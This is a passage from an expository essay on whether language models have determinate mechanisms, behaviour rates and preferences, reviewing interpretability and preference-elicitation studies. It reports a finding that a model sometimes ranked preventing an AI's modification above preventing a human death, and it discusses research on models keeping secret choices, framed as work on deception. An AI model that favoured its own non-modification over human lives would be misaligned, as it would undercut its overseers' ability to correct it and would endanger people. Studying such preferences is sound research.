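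It is a definite fact about GPT-2 that many small parts of it can do the task, so this finding is not evidence of indeterminacy. The finding also may not show what the intact model does, because a search that can switch any of 32,000 connections on or off might assemble a working subnetwork that the model does not normally use.

Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave language models a copying task. Each text consisted of five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. Some texts used rare words and others common ones. An automated method removed the connections that barely affected the output, and those that remained formed a circuit. The researchers did this three times for each of five kinds of text in each of five Pythia models (open research models with 70 million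 to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits for the same kind of word differed almost as much, so the difference may not show that the models copy the two kinds of word differently. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three repetitions, yet a circuit from one repetition was as accurate on the texts from another as on its own. Connections that appeared for only one kind of text improved accuracy on the other kinds 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. When Makou and colleagues swapped activations between rare-word and common-word texts, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models.

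To check that their method could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two quite different rules, depending on a cue in the text, and the method did detect that difference. They did not examine individual token positions or patterns within a component, where the copying of rare and common words might still differ. As for the connections, a single run of the method seems to underdetermine the account. It cannot show which connections matter and which are interchangeable, but repeated runs can.

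Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that some researchers now want the field's claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reproduce each other's claims about GPT-2 and the two names if they made different but defensible choices, such as how to disable a connection or how to score a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit.

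The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers were mainly responsible, and the statements differed for 73 per cent of pairs. The early layers were mainly responsible in about 48 per cent of the circuits, and the late layers in 44 per cent. Even among pairs of equal size, 27 per cent differed on which layers were mainly responsible. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement of only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so Mahale rejects the idea that they are different descriptions of one mechanism. However, circuits of equal size agreed with one another more often than random subnetworks did, so they were not arbitrary.

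Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method, so both results can be right. Part of the disagreement Mahale found is probably due to underspecification. The connections that are enough for a task need not be the ones whose removal does the most harm, and asking for "the circuit" does not specify which is wanted. But using the same scoring method for all circuits only reduced the disagreement from 73 to 59 per cent. The remaining disagreement shows that a single analysis is not enough to settle the claim, at least for this one small model and task.

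### How many neurons does an answer need?

Many demonstrations concern a group of neurons rather than a full circuit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. With 18 neurons removed, the model answered "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

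Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character is. The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

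A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence as the correct answer's score minus the intermediate answer's score. When the difference was under four points, 13 of 15 cases had separate subsets that worked, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. At temperature 1, a four-point difference makes the correct answer's first token about 55 times as probable as the intermediate answer's. Yavuz chose the four-point cutoff after seeing some of the results, and so calls this finding exploratory.

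The pattern may have a simple explanation. The neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose 12 neurons can together move the scores by six points. If the lead is two points, they can be divided into two groups that each move the scores by three, and either group changes the answer. If the lead is four, two separate groups would together have to move the scores by more than eight points, which these neurons can't do. The number of "alternative mechanisms" would then depend on how easy the answer was to overturn, even if the neurons worked the same way in both cases. The effect of every subset was known, and "the neurons responsible" did not identify a single group, so on this reading the result shows neither indeterminacy nor underdetermination.

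Yavuz also found that two ways of removing neurons gave conflicting results. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in a small Qwen model to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. By the usual standards, this would show that the 12 neurons mattered to the answer. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect.

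The explanation is that these activations hardly changed from one question to the next. Their typical size was about 2.5, and their typical variation was about 0.12. The model depended on the signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other city. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on the neurons, and swapping tests whether it depends on their particular values for this question. "Do these neurons matter?" is underspecified until someone says which kind of dependence they mean.

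### Can any algorithm be mapped onto any network?

A sceptic could go further and suggest that so many accounts succeed because an algorithm is only a way of describing a network, and there is no fact about which algorithm the network runs. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this worry to an argument made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Putnam and Searle argued that if running a program only requires a mapping from physical states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program.

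A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states. We can label the first "the inputs are 0 and 1", the second "at least one is 1", the third "not both are 1" and the fourth "the output is 1". Under these labels, the rock has run algorithm A. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain what is wrong with the labels.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, replied that a system needs more than a matching sequence to really implement a computation. It must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding way. The rock fails this test because it has no part that stands for the second input, so nobody can change that input and see the output change from 1 to 0. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability apply the same standard to neural networks when they intervene on them.

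Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the standard is not strict enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They showed that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some mapping makes the two match perfectly, even under interventions. The theorem holds if the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps enough information to tell them all apart, every layer has, for each output, a state that leads to it, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions in practice.

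The XOR example helps show why this works. If a layer's activations differ for all four input pairs, a complicated enough mapping can extract "at least one" from them, or "only the first", or any other intermediate value. Interventions do not rule this out, because the mapping also determines which new activations count as changing "only the first" from 0 to 1. It can select activations that lead to the output algorithm B requires.

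Sutter and colleagues then tried this on untrained Pythia models, which had random parameters and could not do the task with the two names. The mapping, a small neural network, matched these models to the algorithm about the order of the names with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. A mapping this powerful can supply the computation that it is supposed to find, so the result does not show that an untrained model already contains the algorithm.

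Of the results here, the theorem comes closest to showing indeterminacy. Every algorithm for the task already has a perfect score, so more interventions of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. But that conclusion depends on allowing every mapping, and the rock example already gave a reason not to allow them all.

### Better mappings and harder tests

The most common restriction is to linear mappings, which can rotate a layer's activations but cannot bend or fold them. One argument for the restriction is that later parts of a network can easily use a linear pattern. The restriction also affected the results of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where linear mappings did not match the algorithm to untrained models, and the match improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. Geiger and others had earlier used linear mappings on a small network that judged whether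 two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Rotating the activations revealed the steps of the expected algorithm, which did not correspond to any set of individual neurons.

However, networks may not always store information linearly. Researchers have trained small networks that store sequences in a way no linear mapping can recover. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a step of an algorithm stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that neural networks store some concepts non-linearly. If such cases exist, a linear test will miss real mechanisms, but a more flexible test may detect mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks. Requiring linearity seems reasonable as a default for experiments, but less so as a definition of running an algorithm.

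Another reply is to require that an explanation also work on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated mapping on new names, its accuracy was low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as statistical: the larger and more complex the range of possible explanations, the more likely researchers are to find a spurious one that fits. Testing on new cases is the usual protection against this.

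Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but deny that every such match is an explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows. An explanation that predicts this is better than one that fits only the shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

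On this view, the question "does the network implement algorithm A?" has an answer, but the answer is yes for so many algorithms that it is of little interest. It is more useful to ask whether the network will go on behaving as algorithm A would, and evidence can answer that. This view helps less with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noisy versions of them. If two accounts of a network made the same predictions about every input, every intervention and all further training, it is hard to see what fact could make one of them the better account. None of these experiments has shown that two accounts match in all these ways.

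Another view is that the many circuits share one mechanism. Two copies of a program may use different parts of a computer's memory and still run the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues take this view of their 75 circuits. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions, and cite evidence that the algorithm for a task can remain stable during training while the components that carry it out change.

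This reply works only if "the same mechanism" means more than "the same outputs", since algorithms A and B have the same outputs, as do the program that adds and the program that looks up sums. The circuits must also respond in the same way to interventions. Makou and colleagues' circuits did well on such tests, but Mahale's did not behave alike even on the original task, so the reply covers only some cases of multiple circuits.

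Méloux and colleagues mention a more pragmatic option, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model instead of asking for a unique one. That is enough for many purposes, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, since either account might predict the answers so far.

Whether there is one correct account depends largely on how detailed the question is. The largest of the five Pythia models has about 80,000 connections, and there are many equally good answers to exactly which of them copy the word. The less detailed question of how the model copies the word has a better-supported answer. Certain components find the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and copy what came next. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Makou and colleagues identified 25 components with this pattern, and all 25 were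 in the core shared by the circuits for rare and common words.

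## If replies vary, is there a fact about what a model would do?

People can find out how a model behaves without looking inside it. To learn whether a chatbot would advise a user to accept a job offer, for example, they can ask it. But the chatbot may say yes the first time and no the second, and its answer may change again if the user writes "take the job" instead of "accept the offer". A sceptic concludes that "What would the model advise?" has no answer, because there are only separate replies and none of them counts as what the model would do any more than the others.

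Some experiments support the sceptic. Blumer (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how models choose among options when none is clearly best. The models had strong and reproducible preferences for features such as length, alphabetical order and sound, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could radically change which options they favoured. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. It concludes that a model whose choice flips when the labels change from a/b to x/y, or when the options swap places, "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form".

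The sceptic points out that a model's replies vary when the prompt is identical, and also when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Collecting more replies to the same prompt helps with the first problem but not the second.

### The rate of a behaviour

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt dissolves in water every time, but a disposition can also involve chance, like a bent coin's tendency to land heads nine times in ten. If a model's dispositions involve chance, asking what it would do means asking how probable each kind of reply is.

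*Heads or Tails* (2025) provides a convenient way to make this precise. It counts the sampling step as part of the language model and treats the random numbers as inputs, just like the prompt. The rate of a behaviour B is then the total probability of the replies that count as B:

$$r_B(M, c, S) = \sum_{y \in B} P_{M,S}(y \mid c)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $c$ is the context, $S$ is the sampling rule (the temperature and any removal of improbable tokens), and $y$ is a complete reply. Changing any of these can change the rate. In the toy model, with the context "The sky was", the rate of "grey" is 0.24 at temperature 1, 0.12 at temperature 0.5, and 0 if the system always picks the most probable token. These rates do not conflict, because each is the answer to a question about a different sampling rule.

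B needs a definition too. Suppose 15 per cent of replies clearly advise the user to accept the job, and another 2 per cent say "probably, if the pay is good". The rate is 15 or 17 per cent, depending on whether the hesitant replies count as advice to accept. So the rate is slightly vague, but it is clearly not 50 per cent.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question once, gets a yes, and wonders what it would have said a minute later. With the same random numbers, and everything else equal, it would have given the same reply. The sceptic is right that with new random numbers there may be no fact about which reply it would have given, just as there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed on a toss that nobody made. But there is still a fact about how probable each reply was. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot give medical advice needs to know those probabilities, not the outcome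 of one imaginary conversation.

### Estimating the rate from a sample

Suppose a researcher samples 20 replies to one prompt, and 3 of them show behaviour B. The observed rate is 15 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which rates are reasonably compatible with the sample:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

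The observed rate $\hat p$ is 0.15, the sample size $n$ is 20, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is centred on 0.206 with a margin of 0.154 on each side, so it runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. If many researchers repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval this way, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Replies showing B | Replies sampled | 95% interval for the rate |
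|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 5% to 36% |
| 30 | 200 | 11% to 21% |
| 300 | 2,000 | 13.5% to 16.6% |

A sample of 20 replies can miss a fairly common behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 10 per cent of replies, about one sample in eight will contain no instance of it.

The interval is wide because the researcher has seen only twenty replies, and more replies would narrow it. If the reply is a single token, such as "A" or "B", anyone with access to the next-token distribution can read the rate from it without sampling.

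### Different replies at temperature zero

A system's replies to the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token and so should give the same reply each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

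The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,238 would round to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits, but a network performs billions of additions, so a different order can slightly change the scores it gives to possible next tokens. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

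Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in replies to how busy the service is, which a user cannot see or control. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how busy the service is, and it affects the order of the additions. The lab ruled out a common explanation, that the many processors in a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the network's computation gives identical results when it runs again on exactly the same set of requests. After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

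Consistency makes the system slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds and the best consistent version took 42. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models, caused an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. SGLang also lets users choose the seed for each request, so they can get the same reply again even above temperature zero.

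Variation at temperature zero therefore has an engineering cause, and it doesn't show that there is no fact about what the model would write. The parameters, prompt, software, hardware and batch size settled each reply, and the replies differed because the batch size did. Anyone who asks what the model would write at temperature zero can specify the batch size as well. They can also treat server load as another source of chance and give a rate for each reply, which for "Queens" was about 99 per cent in the test.

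A reply can be perfectly repeatable without reflecting a strong tendency. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" a probability of 0.49, it will say yes every time at temperature zero, if the arithmetic is consistent, and about half the time at temperature 1. A researcher who tested it only at temperature zero could not tell from the replies that "no" was almost as likely.

### Which contexts count?

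Rewording the prompt raises a problem that larger samples cannot solve. Suppose a chatbot advises users to accept a job in 15 per cent of replies under one wording and 60 per cent under another. A million replies to each wording would establish both rates almost exactly, but would not determine a single overall rate. If users choose the two wordings equally often, the overall rate is 37.5 per cent. If nine in ten choose the wording with the lower rate, it is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 60, or 19.5 per cent. The overall rate is an average over contexts, so someone has to decide how much weight each context gets.

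*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the usual tests for tendencies such as bias and flattery. These tests often reduce a model's behaviour to a single score, which depends on the mix of situations the test happens to contain.

Repeating a single prompt gives a more precise estimate for that prompt only, so a narrow interval can be misleading about the rate across all reasonable wordings. If half of those wordings always produce B and the other half never do, twenty replies to one wording will show a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, with an interval only 16 points wide, although the overall rate is 50 per cent. One reply to each of twenty randomly chosen wordings would give a far better estimate of the overall rate.

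How to weight the prompts depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor should use the questions its patients ask. A safety tester may care more about the worst context than the average one. "How often does the model do B?" is therefore underspecified, though it has a definite answer for each of these purposes.

Rates that depend on context can still be facts about the model, though a sceptic may deny it, because ordinary dispositions also depend on circumstances. A glass that breaks if it falls on stone usually survives a fall onto carpet, and we still call it fragile. The important question is how much the rates vary across contexts that ought to make no difference, and experiments can measure that. Blumer found large effects of wording, while Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found smaller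 ones. They asked nine open models to choose among flights, restaurants and products. Each model's most probable choices became clear after relatively few samples, and the results depended more on which model answered than on the wording of the prompt.

Context matters especially for claims about preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that to want something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On this view, a choice that a model makes only in one narrow setting is weak evidence that it wants anything, even if it makes that choice reliably.

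### Can one set of utilities describe a model's choices?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to describe all of a model's choices with a single set of numbers. They gave 23 models many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they put the options in both orders.

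They then looked for a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because the choices varied, they let an outcome's utility vary from one choice to the next around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

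where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In tests on two OpenAI models, the utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options, introduced typing errors or put long, irrelevant software logs before the question. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems have emerged in language models.

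Mazeika and colleagues also answer the objection about surface form. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such pairs as ties made the utilities fit the choices much better. On this reading, a choice that flips with the order is evidence that the model has no preference between those two options, but it may still have firm preferences between others.

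The study is good evidence that one pattern can describe a large model's answers to many questions of one kind. The questions all took the same form, and except in the tests with irrelevant text, they were asked on their own rather than as part of a task.

### Changing the task around the choice

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences stay the same when the model's task changes. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

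In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed significantly between pairs of contexts. They did in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. The researchers then tried smaller changes on Llama 3.3 70B, for which the figure was also 37 per cent. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent. If temperature made no difference, about 5 per cent of tests at this threshold would still be significant by chance, so the temperature result is consistent with no effect.

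In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues calculated utilities for 50 outcomes in each context. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Yet 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and some of these changes matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing one death there when the context was a school essay. In the video script it did so for two regions, and in the other contexts for none.

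Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear even if context had no effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. Two contexts typically differed by a smaller factor, 1.55. Still, this much variation makes it hard to treat an exchange rate like the one Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, as a fixed property of the model.

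A question asked without a task is one more context, and a rather uncommon one in everyday use. This counts against the view that it reveals the model's real preferences and that the writing tasks distort them. It was the second most unusual of the five contexts in the utility experiment, and it drew formal, essay-like reasoning from the models. In the country experiment, it moved all five models towards favouring richer countries, compared with their average across contexts.

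A better objection is that a writer can choose what suits a video script without changing their own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether a model's preferences changed or whether it inferred that the user expected something different. A related dispute is whether preferences belong to the model at all or to a character it plays. Whatever the explanation, how often the models made each choice in each context is a fact about their behaviour.

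These results support claims about "the model's preferences" for the broad order of very different outcomes, at least across the five contexts. For close comparisons and exchange rates, they support only claims about preferences in a particular context. Researchers still publish rankings for whole models. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks the people, companies and countries that AI models value most. Readers need to know which contexts produced such a ranking before they apply it to others.

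### Forced choices and real tasks

A forced choice can make a weak or absent preference look firm. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues studied how the available answers affect the match between models' stated and revealed preferences. To measure stated preferences, they had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where values conflicted. They then calculated the correlation between the value rankings that the two methods produced.

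When the models had to pick a side on both the abstract values and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely from model to model. It rose when they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

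That fall does not show that the models acted against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models answered neutrally so often that few choices remained. One small Mistral model gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma. The three procedures therefore give different answers to the question of how well a model's choices match its stated values, and none of them is uniquely correct.

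Mahajan and colleagues describe the preferences behind neutral answers as indeterminate. That may be right for some of them, but "Depends" can also be a sensible reply to an underspecified question. A person might say that whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, and still have a firm view about each case. Neutral answers to the detailed dilemmas are better evidence that a model has no settled preference, because the dilemmas include much of the detail that the abstract questions leave out.

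The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the models never had to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten developers start work on whatever they chose. The models chose between short and long versions of a task, between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work. The researchers define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether models feel anything.

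The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds required the same amount of text. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract writing they produce when free to write anything. Given a choice between the most and least popular types of question, a model would typically choose the most popular type 97 per cent of the time.

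These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. In choices between questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. The result for professional work is less certain. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position, the correlation was only −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

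This is the best evidence here that models have stable tendencies in what they do as well as in what they say. But Wang and colleagues varied the tasks much more than the setting in which a model chose between them, and one of their findings suggests that the setting matters, because what a model prefers to do with free time depends partly on the tools it has. When the models had "free time" to write, they produced similar work, and 336 of 400 essays were contemplative. When they had free time and software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make pictures of mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

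### One ranking or several?

Even in a single context, a model's choices may not fit any one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. One model sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but the old woman more often than the athlete. In nearly every test, the models were more inconsistent than random noise around a single ranking could explain. Significant inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

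A mixture of consistent rankings can produce this pattern. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, each with a probability of one third. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The same pattern can arise when people with different rankings vote. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, and they suggest that models absorb the conflicting values of many writers. However, it also took several rankings to describe how some models compared the populations of cities. Those comparisons hardly involve values, so patchy knowledge may explain some of the mixtures.

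*Utility Engineering* found that cycles were rare in the largest models, which this result does not necessarily contradict. Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and counted milder inconsistencies as well as cycles. Their result does help the sceptic identify more precisely which questions lack answers. In the example with three options, every rate has a definite value, but "Which option does the model like best?" has no answer, because answering it requires a single ranking and none exists.

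Describing how a model's choices change with the situation often conveys more than an average rate or a single ranking. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with a bias towards red that has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. The same bias can therefore explain very different mistake rates in the two situations. Using this approach, they estimated tendencies such as risk aversion from one set of tasks and successfully predicted behaviour on others.

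Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs whose efficacy, safety and other qualities were low, medium or high. They used each model's choices on 400 pairs to estimate how much weight it gave each quality. Across all the models and topics, these weights predicted 80 per cent of choices on 100 new pairs, where guessing would get about half right. That would be hard to explain if there were no fact about what the models would do. But when a model named the quality that had mattered most to its choice, its answer agreed with the estimated weights only 61 per cent of the time.

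## Has a model settled on an answer before it states one?

A model can give a reply at a definite rate even if nothing in the system corresponds to that reply until the model writes it. So we can also ask whether the model had settled on any given answer before stating it. Users tend to assume that it had, especially when a chatbot says it has made a choice and is keeping it secret.

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a game in which a chatbot is asked to think of the object. Suppose the user gives up, and the chatbot reveals that the object was a teapot. The user then regenerates the last reply, and this time the object is a bucket, which also fits all the earlier answers. A player who had thought of a teapot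 at the start would name it both times.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never picked an object. Each answer it gave was consistent with the earlier ones and ruled out some objects, and it named one of the remaining objects only when the user asked. They use the game as an analogy for how chatbots play characters, but the claim about the object can be tested separately.

### Where a model could keep a secret

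The argument relies on chance entering only when the system draws a token. Just before the reveal, the text contains the request to think of an object, the chatbot's reply that it has done so, and all the questions and answers, so it includes every token drawn so far. Two runs with the same text are therefore in the same state, apart from tiny rounding differences, and one can't contain a hidden teapot while the other contains a hidden bucket.

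*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) checks the other places where a system might store a secret. The parameters are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. Servers save some intermediate results to avoid processing the same tokens again, but they calculate those results from the tokens, so the results contain no extra information. Features that remember facts about a user between chats are not designed to hold a secret for a single game.

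A model that reasons before it replies could write "teapot" in its hidden reasoning, where the user would not see it. Many systems discard this reasoning after each reply, so the word would be gone by the next question. But OpenAI now lets developers keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. Shanahan and colleagues had already mentioned this exception in a footnote, where they added that a chatbot could also write the object into the visible conversation in code. Their argument therefore applies only when the model has not written its choice down anywhere it can later read.

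### Asking models to choose secretly

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The test program told each model to secretly choose one option from a numbered list of ten and reply only "DONE". The program then inserted "DONE" and the answers to some further questions itself, so the text was the same in every run. When it finally asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten.

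In another version, the instructions told the model that its secret choice was option 8. Both models then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability. Shkolnikov also let the models sample a choice and added it to the text, and later answers matched it in about 99 per cent of branches. This comparison is more informative than the spread of answers alone, because the design guaranteed that the runs could not differ before the final question. The models could reliably keep track of a secret choice, but they had not made one in the original version.

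The result also suggests a different explanation for an earlier finding. Luo and colleagues asked a model at several points in a guessing game what its secret was. The answer kept changing, and they took this to mean that the model's belief was drifting. Shkolnikov saw similar changes when the text contained no choice and almost none when it did. The model in the earlier study may therefore have produced a new answer each time, without any change in belief.

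Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models without asking them to state the number they had picked. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, in separate conversations. If a model picks exactly one number each time and answers honestly, its ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1, however uneven its choices are. For example, a model that picks 7 in 60 per cent of conversations and 3 in the rest will have rates of 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and 0 for the other numbers.

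For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, close to the target of 1, but this was probably a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had twenty. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones might answer differently, but without a record of the choice, they could only imitate the right rates.

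### Hangman with and without private notes

In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the other player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves more than one word possible and that every reply fits one word fixed at the start. Suppose there are six blanks and the player asks whether the word contains an A. If the word is "planet", the host must say yes, and if it is "puzzle", the host must say no. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the host is equally likely to say yes in each and can't be certain to answer correctly in both.

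They then tested four open models in 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

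| Model | Visible conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
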